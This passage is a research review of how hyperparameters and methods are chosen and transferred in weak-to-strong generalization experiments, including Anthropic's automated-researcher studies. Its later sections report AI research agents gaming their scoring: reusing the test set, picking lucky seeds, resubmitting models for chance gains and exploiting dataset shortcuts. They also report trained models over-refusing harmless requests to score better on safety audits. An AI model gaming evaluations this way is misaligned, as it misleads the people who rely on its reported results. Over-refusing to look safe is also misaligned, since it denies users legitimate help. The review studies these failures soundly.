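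The paper gives the number of epochs (two), the batch size (32), and the maximum α and warm-up of the confidence loss, but not the values the team tried, the number of seeds or how the team chose the final values. It is also unclear how the team arrived at a maximum α of 0.75 for "the largest student models" and 0.5 for the rest, because it did not tune on GPT-4, the largest model. The team may have chosen 0.75 using the largest models it did tune and then applied it to GPT-4, or it may have extrapolated from a trend. Anyone repeating the procedure with other models would need to know which.

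### What the headline result covers

In the paper's best-known result, the confidence loss raises median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when a GPT-4 student learns from the smallest supervisor. The median covers all 22 tasks, including the eight used for tuning. The result tests whether the settings work for a larger student and, on the held-out tasks only, whether they also work for a new task at the same time.

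Tuning on some of the tasks probably inflated the gain of about 55 points somewhat, but it is hard to see how it could have produced most of it. The median of 22 scores lies midway between the 11th and the 12th, so at least 11 tasks must have reached it. If all eight tuning tasks did, then at least three of the other 14 did too. If the footnote is more accurate and development exposed about 11 tasks, those tasks could in principle make up the entire upper half, however poorly the rest did. That is unlikely, since every exposed task would have to do at least as well as every held-out one. The gain is also much larger than the 15 points or less that the researchers got from using ground truth to choose when to stop.

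The paper doesn't compare the datasets used for tuning with the others or give a separate median PGR for either group, but readers can estimate PGR from the curves in an appendix figure. The figure has a panel for each dataset, showing test accuracy with plain training and with the confidence loss. For confidentiality, the researchers replaced the datasets' names with numbers in a random order, but they identify numbers 5 to 12 as the tuning set.

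Because the names are hidden, readers also can't check how new the held-out tasks were, for example whether the four ETHICS datasets ended up on both sides of the split. The paper doesn't explain how the team picked the eight. Their consecutive numbers suggest that the team either took them as a block from the random order, which would amount to a random split, or placed them together afterward.

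### Chess and reward modelling

For its other two domains, the paper describes no proxy tasks. The researchers treated chess puzzles as one task and ChatGPT reward modelling as another, although the reward-modelling data was a mixture of several datasets. Neither domain therefore had a second task of the same kind to tune on. The team could have carried the NLP settings over, but the basic ones differ:

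| Domain | Epochs | Batch size | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP tasks | 2 | 32 | On weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | 32 | None |
| Reward modelling | 1 | 220 | None |

Burns and colleagues don't say how they chose the chess and reward-modelling values. It is also unclear how they chose the number of epochs in a smaller image-classification experiment, where they trained linear probes for 20 epochs on one student and five on another. That experiment used 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for evaluation, with no separate validation set.

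The methods also changed between domains. The paper's opening results figure shows the best method for each domain, which was the confidence loss for NLP and bootstrapping for chess. In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the NLP tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward modelling, the best method was extra training on the text of the data without the preference labels, and the student in that figure is at the level of GPT-3.5, not the held-out GPT-4. The paper acknowledges that none of its methods works consistently in every setting.

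The 2023 experiments therefore follow the protocol only in part. They test frozen settings on new language datasets and a new model size, but for chess and reward modelling, the researchers compared methods on the same task they reported results for.

### How papers from 2025 chose their settings

Later researchers could follow this example and build on the released code. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a student on its own answers to questions it can probably answer correctly, and on weak labels for the rest. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) discard questions for which the supervisor's labels seem uncertain. The table compares their choices with those of three other papers from the same year.

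| Paper | Settings | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Basic training settings | Inherited defaults |
| Lang and colleagues | Four settings specific to their method | Not stated; the same values for every task |
| Shi and colleagues | Basic training settings on SciQ, a set of science questions | Inherited defaults |
| Shi and colleagues | Thresholds for discarding questions in maths | Ground truth, on the test set |
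| Pawelczyk and colleagues | α, warm-up and epochs in the robustness experiment | Ground truth, with no separate validation set |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | Settings of three losses | Ground truth, with no separate validation set |
| *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Settings of a measure that predicts how well students will do | Fixed across datasets in two experiments; best result per dataset in the third |

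None of the papers reports tuning these settings on proxy tasks or validating them against weak labels. Four of the five papers use ground truth, but five papers are too few to estimate how common each practice is. The cases also differ in seriousness. The last paper searched up to 98 combinations per dataset, but it disclosed the search and was tuning a predictor of students' results rather than the students themselves. Anthropic's work with automated researchers is an exception to the general pattern, since Anthropic also tried the researchers' methods on new tasks.

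Part of the explanation may be how experimenters divide their data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which is typical in this respect, splits a dataset about harmless replies into three sets of 4,000 examples, for training the base models, weak labelling and testing. With that layout, an experimenter can compare settings by their true accuracy only on the test set. The choice of settings can matter a good deal. When the researchers trained students for more epochs, accuracy fell, and the largest GPT-2 student ended up below the 90.95% of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model.

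Research on weakly supervised learning offers a better way to tune without proxy tasks. In a benchmark of hyperparameter selection, *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) gives the validation set the same kind of incomplete labels as the training set. For each data split, the researchers try 20 random configurations, judge them by criteria that need only those incomplete labels, and use ordinary labels only for testing. Weak-to-strong researchers could adopt this setup directly, although it would still reward strong models for copying their weak supervisors' errors.

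### Inherited defaults as frozen settings

Using another team's defaults avoids a search on the new task's ground truth. The defaults serve as frozen settings, and the earlier team's tasks are the proxies. Whether the defaults are independent of the new task depends on where they came from. Lang and colleagues took their basic settings from OpenAI's released code and tested on three question-answering datasets, SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, all of which are among the 22 that Burns and colleagues used. If the defaults came from the 2023 tuning and any of the three was in the tuning set, its true labels had already influenced the settings. Readers can't check this from the paper by Burns and colleagues because it identifies the datasets by number.

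Default settings can also be a poor fit. Lang and colleagues used Qwen-14B, an open model, as the student. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss reached a PGR of 61% on SciQ but −11% on BoolQ, meaning the BoolQ student did worse than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the BoolQ PGR rose to 33%. We can't tell from a comparison run on defaults whether the poor BoolQ result came from the loss or only from its settings. Pawelczyk and colleagues, for instance, found that their students needed a much smaller α than the original.

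For their own method, Lang and colleagues kept four settings constant across all experiments. They therefore did not tune these settings separately for each task, but they could have chosen them based on average results over the same three tasks.

Lang and colleagues did use ground truth from a proxy task for another purpose, to train part of the method. This part estimates which questions the student can already answer, before the student learns from weak labels. They trained it on ARC, a separate set of science questions, by comparing the model's answers with the true ones, and then used it on the three test datasets.

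The choice of proxy made little difference to the students' accuracy. When the researchers replaced ARC with either of two other datasets, accuracy on SciQ stayed between 89.8% and 90.7%, compared with 88.1% for plain training. But the component's ability to tell which questions the model knows did not transfer to every task. The researchers scored this ability on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On SciQ, a component trained on ARC's science questions scored 89, close to the 92 from training on SciQ itself. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, training on ARC gave a score of 48, no better than guessing, while training on GSM8K itself gave 69. A hyperparameter tuned on one domain could likewise fail on another.

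### What frozen thresholds would have scored

Shi and colleagues published their results for every threshold they tried, so we can work out what they would have reported under the protocol. Their supervisor answers each question ten times. If its most common answer makes up at least a set share of the ten, the question and that answer go into the student's training data. In a second stage, the trained student repeatedly answers discarded questions. The answers that pass a second threshold are added to the training data with their questions, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined set.

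With Llama 3 models, the paper reports that PGR rose from 7% to 121% on GSM8K and from 36% to 121% on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. A PGR above 100% means the student outscored the ceiling model. The 121% figures are the best of 24 threshold settings on GSM8K and the best of 23 on MATH, all scored on the test sets, while plain training had no threshold to choose.

The next table shows what would have happened if the researchers had instead tuned the thresholds on one of the two tasks and kept them fixed for the other. It includes only the cases where they ran the chosen thresholds on both tasks. DeepSeek is the second model family in the paper.

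| Student and method | Thresholds chosen on | Scored on | PGR when frozen | Best PGR on that task | Regret | PGR of plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, first stage only | GSM8K (70%) | MATH | 113% | 113% | 0 | 36% |
| Llama 3, first stage only | MATH (70%) | GSM8K | 99% | 99% | 0 | 7% |
| Llama 3, both stages | GSM8K (60%, 60%) | MATH | 72% | 121% | 49 | 36% |
| Llama 3, both stages | MATH (70%, 80%) | GSM8K | 115% | 121% | 6 | 7% |
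| DeepSeek, first stage only | GSM8K (70%) | MATH | 61% | 120% | 59 | 66% |
| DeepSeek, first stage only | MATH (30%) | GSM8K | 74% | 83% | 9 | 51% |

Filtering beats plain training in five of the six cases, so most of the evidence for the method holds, though the gain is sometimes smaller than published. With both stages, Llama 3 would have recovered 72% of the gap on MATH, twice the result of plain training but far below the published figure. In the DeepSeek case with the largest regret, the frozen threshold would have made filtering look slightly harmful.

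Regret is much larger when thresholds tuned on GSM8K are used on MATH than the other way around. In the DeepSeek case, this is probably because the supervisor gets 48% of GSM8K right but only 11% of MATH. A supervisor that weak rarely gives the same answer seven times out of ten, so a threshold of 70% probably leaves the student with few questions, most of them easy. Shi and colleagues found with Llama 3 that strict filtering removes the hard problems first.

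Some of the regret is due to chance, because the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are narrow. On MATH, Llama 3's 49 points of regret correspond to 4.6 points of accuracy, or 23 of the 500 test questions, and each score has a standard error of about two points. The researchers retested the DeepSeek students on 5,000 questions. The pair of thresholds that had looked best fell from a PGR of 127% to 107%, partly because the supervisor and ceiling scores also changed, and a different pair came first.

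The same pattern appears on two classification tasks, PAWS (paraphrases) and the justice part of ETHICS. With a Qwen-14B student, the best of four thresholds beat plain training by 7 points of PGR on PAWS (at 80%) and by 4 on ETHICS (at 90%). With the two thresholds swapped, the advantage would have been zero on PAWS and 2 points on ETHICS. Most of the apparent gain on these tasks therefore depends on knowing the answers to the task being scored.

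Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best thresholds vary considerably between tasks, and they leave automatic selection to future work. One rule could set the threshold based on how often the supervisor repeats its own answers on the new task. This rule would need no ground truth for that task, and the experimenter could tune its constants on proxy tasks.

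## What happened when AI-discovered methods were moved to new tasks?

Experimenters can search over whole training methods as well as settings such as α. In two studies from 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had AI agents invent and compare methods, then tried the best ones elsewhere. The first study, by Wen and colleagues, directly tested whether weak-to-strong methods found on one task also work on others. The best method worked on both new tasks, and another worked on only one. But the researchers could retune each method's hyperparameters on the new tasks, so the results don't show how the methods would have scored with their original settings.

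### The search on one task

The task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, then worked on the problem for five days, for a combined total of about 800 hours. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the other agents' findings on a shared forum. The researchers removed the true labels from the agents' workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

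Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. When the researchers left these suggestions out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best PGR without them was almost triple the human result.

### Which method went where

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods found on the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether maths solutions are correct and judging whether programs are. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's production training system.

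| Method | Chat (PGR) | Maths (PGR) | Code (PGR) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 | – |
| Second transferred method | – | 0.75 | Made results worse | – |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | – | – | +0.5 points, within noise |

A dash means the researchers report no result. On code, the best AI-discovered method scored 0.47, still about twice the score of the best human-tuned method.

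Accounts of the Sonnet trial disagree about which method it used. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect of the "winning method" vanished in production. The more specific technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies the method as EM posterior. By that account, the trial is no evidence that the 0.97 method fails on production models, because nobody tried it on one.

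EM posterior is meant to correct the weak labels before the student learns from them. It first gets the untrained strong model's prediction for each example. It then estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on examples of that kind, and combines the prediction and the estimate into a new label. After training a student on the new labels, it uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats the cycle once.

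This can only work if the strong model's predictions before training are informative. In the Sonnet trial, the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, since they tried only a forced choice between "A" and "B" with no reasoning first. They give a similar explanation for the failure on code, where the second transferred method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much worse on code than on maths.

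Both failures therefore seem to come from a condition that held on the original task but not on the new one. An experimenter could partly check for this without ground truth, because the strength of the model's preferences can be measured before training. A frozen rule could apply EM posterior only when that strength exceeds a threshold chosen on the proxy tasks, and plain training otherwise. The rule would not catch cases where the model is confident and wrong.

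### Transferring a method is easier than transferring its settings

Wen and colleagues allowed themselves to tune hyperparameters on maths and code, but not to add or remove parts of a method. They don't say which ones they changed, how many values they tried, or whether they used ground truth to choose between them.

If they did use ground truth, the scores reflect oracle tuning and may be higher than the settings from chat would have achieved. Wen and colleagues report only one score per task, so nobody can calculate the transfer regret. On code, a regret of about 0.24 would remove the best method's lead over the human-tuned baseline, and freezing the filtering thresholds of Shi and colleagues produced a regret of 0.59 in the worst case. But the human baseline was also tuned by hand, so a fair comparison would freeze the settings of both.

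The line between a method and its settings is also less clear than the rule suggests. Another of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, scores every training example on four signals, such as whether similar examples have the same weak label, and trains the student on the top-scoring half. The share of examples to keep and the weights on the signals are all settings. But changing the share from half to all in effect removes the method's main component and leaves something close to plain training, and setting a weight to zero removes a signal. Someone retuning a method with many such constants has a lot of freedom to build a different method for each task.

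Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, but none scored above 0.93, so the 0.97 method isn't among them. Readers can't tell how many settings it has or how much retuning could have helped it. Running each method one extra time on each task, with the chat settings and before any retuning, would have tested both kinds of transfer.

### How the test set became a validation set

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. They learned a little about the test set from each score and used it to decide what to try next, so the test set served as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In an extreme case, an agent picked a lucky random seed and used the resulting model to train the next generation of models, so the luck carried over. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

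Repeated scoring doesn't always mislead this badly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based research agents eight machine-learning tasks and checked their models on fresh examples. In one experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat their previous best, which left little room to fit the quirks of the validation set. They still did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. With 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the last improvement's measured accuracy is guaranteed to be within 4.7 points of the true value, with 95% confidence.

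Bertran and colleagues got a very different result when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh examples. Reusing a test set can therefore inflate scores by different amounts, depending on what the agents do with it. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed its setup, but the 0.97 is still the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably somewhat too high.

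Fresh examples from the same dataset would correct for luck, but they would not show whether a method depends on that dataset's peculiarities. Wen and colleagues searched for methods on chat and kept maths and code for the transfer test because agents had found shortcuts on those two tasks that used neither the weak supervisor nor the strong model's knowledge. In the maths data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In the code data, some of the models that wrote the solutions were right more often than others, and agents learned to tell the models' solutions apart.

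To guard against such tricks, the researchers made part of each test set out of distribution, meaning that it came from a different source or difficulty level than the training data. For maths, the training problems came from a large general collection and the out-of-distribution ones from AIME, an American competition. For code, the out-of-distribution problems were harder than the training problems. The shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution problems.

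This is probably because the splits changed the problems but left the patterns behind the shortcuts intact. For example, a harder programming problem doesn't stop one model from being a better programmer than another. An out-of-distribution split exposes a trick only if the trick stops working there, and designers can't easily ensure that for tricks they haven't thought of. The split also counted towards the scores that agents saw, so the agents could optimise for it.

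Moving methods from chat to maths and code avoids most of this. The agents developed the methods on different data, and the ban on new components kept out tricks made for the new tasks. Wen and colleagues recommend going further by letting agents search on several domains at once and then testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

### Separating optimisation, selection and test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner adopted much of this advice in the follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). The study has no weak supervisor, so it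 is not a weak-to-strong experiment, but its way of dividing the data would suit one.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents optimise | PGR on the chat test set | Three to five benchmarks for each behaviour |
| Researchers select the method using | The same PGR | One held-out benchmark that agents never see |
| Researchers test the method on | Maths and code, with retuning allowed | An audit that plays no part in any choice |

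The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes, which has the same form as PGR. The agents maximise the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. As a rule for choosing settings on proxy tasks, the geometric mean falls between the ordinary mean and the worst case. In the earlier example with proxies A, B and C, it would be .45 at α = 0.5 and .36 at α = 0.75. Choosing by the geometric mean would therefore avoid α = 0.75, which had the best ordinary mean but collapsed on C.

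Of the leading methods, Chen and colleagues then keep the one that scores best on the held-out benchmark. This makes the benchmark a validation set for that choice, as they point out, so the chosen method's score on it is slightly too high. The separate selection step still helps because it compares far fewer methods. If 150 equally good methods have independent errors, the best-scoring one will seem about 2.6 standard errors better than it is. With three methods, the figure is about 0.85 standard errors, or at most about three percentage points on a benchmark with 200 questions, a typical size in the study.

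The final test uses Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The researchers don't use these ratings to select anything, so lucky selection can't make the results look better than they are.

An experimenter with ten weak-to-strong tasks could copy this design by searching over settings on six tasks, comparing the best three settings on two more, and scoring the winner once on the last two. Chen and colleagues also finalized a written description of each method before anyone saw its result. Their monitoring system still flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

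### Results on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the study by the same three researchers, gives the share of the gap closed on the optimised benchmarks. The table also shows the larger models on which they tried the selected methods.

| Behaviour | Gap closed | Model used in the search | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
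| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
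| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |

On the held-out benchmark, the top method from the search beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. In the audit, the selected method also beat the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length. But scores on a test of following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check for lost abilities could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

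Some improvements carried over to the audit much more than others. For prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model processes), the audit rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the best possible rating. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the way. The benchmark results for the two behaviours were nearly the same, so good scores on these proxies were a poor guide to how much of the improvement would transfer.

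The last part of the search also gained little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking for deception and prompt injection. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking was rated 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method was rated 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The researchers acknowledge that four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to establish a pattern. If the pattern does hold more generally, an experimenter who tunes on proxy tasks loses little by stopping at a reasonably good setting.

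The number of benchmarks in the search mattered more. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it, but only 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third. It also closed 69% on the held-out benchmark, so if the researchers had tested only on that one, they would have concluded that the method worked broadly. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each optimised for a different benchmark, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they hadn't been optimised for.

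A test also stops being independent once agents optimise for it. In separate runs on larger models, the agents optimised the audit rating directly. One of these runs used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. No second audit checked those gains. In a run on the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4, the researchers rejected 73 submissions, 69 of them because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests, which is an easy way to look safer in an audit.

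### Did the settings carry over to larger models?

Most of these tests provide little evidence about hyperparameters. The held-out benchmark and the audit test an already trained model on new questions, whereas a weak-to-strong student is trained again on each held-out task. Only the tests on larger models repeat the training, so only they could show whether hyperparameters transfer.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retuned anything for the larger models. They probably didn't, since each method is a self-contained program with its constants written into the code, and they describe running the selected method on the larger model. The deception method, for example, fixes the learning rate at 0.00005 and makes one pass through the data. The training examples would often have changed, because about three-quarters of all proposed methods use the model being trained to generate some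 of them. In four of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different family, which may have required changes to the code.

The gains on the held-out benchmark persisted on the larger models, and in the audits those models were at least as safe as before training. The audits are stronger evidence because the researchers had already used the held-out benchmark to select the methods. If the constants stayed the same, the same settings still worked in ten cases on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers report no retuned runs on the larger models, so better settings might have produced much bigger gains.

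## Which settings carry over from one task to another?

General training settings, such as the learning rate, seem to carry over fairly well between similar language tasks. Settings that control how much the strong model relies on the weak supervisor's labels, such as α or the share of labels to discard, carry over less well because the best values depend on the supervisor's mistakes, which vary from task to task.

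Most of the evidence is indirect. Measuring transfer directly would require running the full grid of settings on every task, and few researchers have published such results.

| Setting | What its best value depends on | Does a frozen value carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Amount of data, and how far the student must move from its pretrained state | One value worked on 21 datasets, though perhaps not optimally |
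| Epochs and stopping point | How easily the student can learn the supervisor's errors; amount of data | Only if the errors are of a similar kind |
| Confidence weight α | How often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor | Sometimes; the same value can help one task and hurt another |
| Class-balance threshold | Share of "yes" answers | Only between tasks with the same share; a rule does better |
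| Share of weak labels filtered out | Accuracy of the weak labels, and how well confidence predicts it | Poorly |
| Probe layer and regularisation | Where the model represents the task; noise in the labels | Mostly, in one study with one pair of models |

### The learning rate

EleutherAI's replication is the broadest test of a single set of hyperparameters. The team trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, using the 22 datasets from the 2023 experiments, a second version of one of them, and two new ones. Every student trained for up to three epochs with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.00008, and early stopping on weak labels. In the standard runs, α was 0.5. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that had a gap left to recover.

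The experimenter did not have to retune the learning rate to get a positive result. We don't know whether 0.00008 was the best value for each dataset, because EleutherAI published no sweep of learning rates. Tuning it for each dataset might have improved the results only slightly everywhere, or by a lot on a few datasets.

The amount of data is the task property most likely to matter. The learning rate times the number of training steps roughly limits how far the student can move from its pretrained state. Three epochs in batches of 32 take about 940 steps on 10,000 examples but only about 190 on 2,000. At the same learning rate, the student trained on the smaller dataset therefore stays much closer to its pretrained state. One remedy is to hold the number of steps constant across tasks instead of the number of epochs, as the T-Few recipe did with 1,000 steps.

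### Epochs and the stopping point

The best time to stop training depends on the kind of errors in the weak labels, even when the number of errors stays the same. Burns and colleagues showed this by flipping just enough of a dataset's true labels to match the accuracy of a real weak supervisor. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct.

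Students trained on these equally accurate labels behaved very differently. With a real supervisor's labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They began to learn the errors much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to pick up. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. An experimenter who tuned the number of epochs on labels with random errors would therefore train too long on labels whose errors follow a learnable pattern.

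The amount of data also matters. In the simulations from *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student with 2,000 weakly labelled examples ended up better than its supervisor, but one with 20,000 peaked early and then got worse. A number of epochs tuned on 2,000 examples would miss that early peak.

Stopping on weak labels adapts to some of this. If the errors are random, a student cannot predict them on new examples, so its agreement with held-out weak labels is highest when it has learned the task best. But if the errors follow a pattern, agreement keeps rising while the student learns the pattern, and training stops too late. This probably explains part of the 10 points of PGR lost by stopping on weak labels in the 2023 experiments. Tuning a stopping time on proxy tasks could recover some of that loss, provided the supervisor's errors are about as easy to learn on the held-out task as on the proxies.

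### The confidence weight

Because α influences whether the student keeps its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor, the best α depends on how often the student is right in those cases. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss with α = 0.5 did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. The average benefit could still be due to chance, since a t-test on the differences gives p = .135 and a Wilcoxon test, which uses their ranks, gives p = .079. The 2023 results also suggest that the effect should be small for models this close in size.

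Lang and colleagues' experiments allow a similar comparison with two supervisors and one student, Qwen-14B. The table gives the PGR for plain training and for training with the confidence loss, with the same settings throughout.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain training | Confidence loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 65% | 46% | 61% | +15 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 65% | 4% | −11% | −15 |
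| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67% | 21% | 27% | +6 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 84% | 45% | 59% | +15 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 79% | 18% | 33% | +15 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79% | 21% | 21% | 0 |

An experimenter who used SciQ as the only proxy would choose the confidence loss with either supervisor. On BoolQ, that choice would lose 15 points of PGR with GPT-2 as the supervisor and gain 15 with Qwen-1.8B. GPT-2 is about equally accurate on SciQ and BoolQ, so setting α by the supervisor's accuracy would not have prevented the 15-point drop.

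One difference between the two tasks is how much the student improved without the loss. With GPT-2's labels, plain training took the student to 78% on SciQ but only to 66% on BoolQ. A student that is barely more accurate than its supervisor has few good predictions of its own for the loss to reinforce. This would also fit Burns and colleagues' finding that the loss could do harm on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. But the pattern does not hold in every row of the table. With Qwen-1.8B, the plain students on BoolQ and CosmosQA were about equally accurate, yet the loss helped only one of them.

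The benefit can also disappear when the supervisor's errors become easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Any α that worked well on the ordinary tasks would have failed here.

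### Deciding question by question

Lang and colleagues choose the training label for each question instead of using one α for a whole task. They trained a classifier called P(IK), short for "probability that I know", on ARC's science questions. If its estimate for a question is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, the student trains on the weak label adjusted to take account of the labels of similar questions.

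The next table compares the ARC classifier with classifiers trained on each target dataset's own ground truth. Scores are on the same scale as before, where 50 is chance. The last column gives the ARC classifier's above-chance score as a share of the above-chance score of the classifier trained on the target dataset.

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ARC | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
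| SciQ (science) | 92 | 89 | 93% |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 85 | 79 | 83% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 88 | 80 | 79% |
| Winogrande (commonsense puzzles) | 73 | 64 | 58% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 69 | 48 | None |

The transfer gets worse as the tasks become less like science questions. The tasks also become harder for the model, which was much less accurate on Winogrande and GSM8K than on SciQ, CosmosQA and ARC, so the results don't show whether the subject or the difficulty caused the drop. To find out, an experimenter could train the classifier on easy maths problems and test it on hard ones.

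These scores also don't test the cut-off of 0.8, because they depend only on how the classifier ranks the questions within a dataset. A fixed cut-off requires 0.8 to mean the same thing on every dataset. A classifier could rank the questions of a new task perfectly and still put all of them above 0.8, and the student would then never see a weak label. Lang and colleagues used the same cut-off for all three tasks on which they trained students, and the students did better than with plain training, so 0.8 was at least workable there.

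### The class-balance threshold

The threshold in the confidence loss is the easiest setting to reason about. It sets what share of the student's answers the loss treats as a firm "yes" rather than a firm "no". The best share is the true share of "yes" answers, so the usual half is right for any balanced task.

If only 10% of a task's correct answers are "yes" and the threshold makes half of the student's firm answers "yes", at least 40% of those firm answers are wrong, and the loss then reinforces the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing mechanism had little effect for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few cases. They also tried simpler losses that push the student's probabilities away from 0.5, and these did badly when one class was much more common than the other.

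Their recommended rule, which estimates the share from the supervisor's predictions, should carry over better than any fixed number, but it depends on how accurate those predictions are. If the supervisor answers "yes" 20% of the time when the true share is 10%, at least a tenth of the student's firm answers are still wrong. Small batches also cause errors. In a random batch of 32 drawn from data where the true share is 10%, the number of correct "yes" answers will often be as low as one or as high as five, so forcing every batch to have three makes some answers wrong.

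EleutherAI processed one example at a time, so it could not split a batch in half. Instead, it set the threshold to the median of the last 32 predictions. A longer window would make the estimated share less noisy on unbalanced tasks.

### How many weak labels to filter out

Discarding doubtful labels leaves the student with fewer but cleaner examples. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once their accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. The pattern was the same on the NLP tasks and in chess.

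A rough calculation shows why. If errors are random and every question has two possible answers, a label that is right with probability *a* is worth about (2*a* − 1)² of a correct label. Keeping a share *q* of the labels, which are right with probability *a_q*, therefore pays off if

$$q\,(2a_q - 1)^2 > (2a - 1)^2$$

Suppose the supervisor labels 10,000 questions with 60% accuracy. Together, those labels are worth about 400 correct ones. If the most confident tenth are 85% accurate, those 1,000 labels are worth about 490, so the student does better with them alone. At 75% accuracy, the full set is worth 2,500 correct labels, which no choice of 1,000 could match. Even if every label kept is correct, breaking even requires keeping 4% of them when the supervisor is 60% accurate, 16% at 70% and 36% at 80%. This agrees well with what Burns and colleagues saw, though real supervisors' errors are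 not random, and a student with more data than it needs has more to gain from cleaning it.

By the same calculation, a milder filter can help with a better supervisor. If the supervisor is 75% accurate and the most confident 60% of its labels are 90% accurate, the filtered set is worth about 3,840 correct labels, compared with 2,500 for the unfiltered set. This may be why Shi and colleagues gained so much from filtering the grade-school maths answers of a supervisor that was right 75% of the time. The formula applies only loosely to that case, because maths problems have many possible answers.

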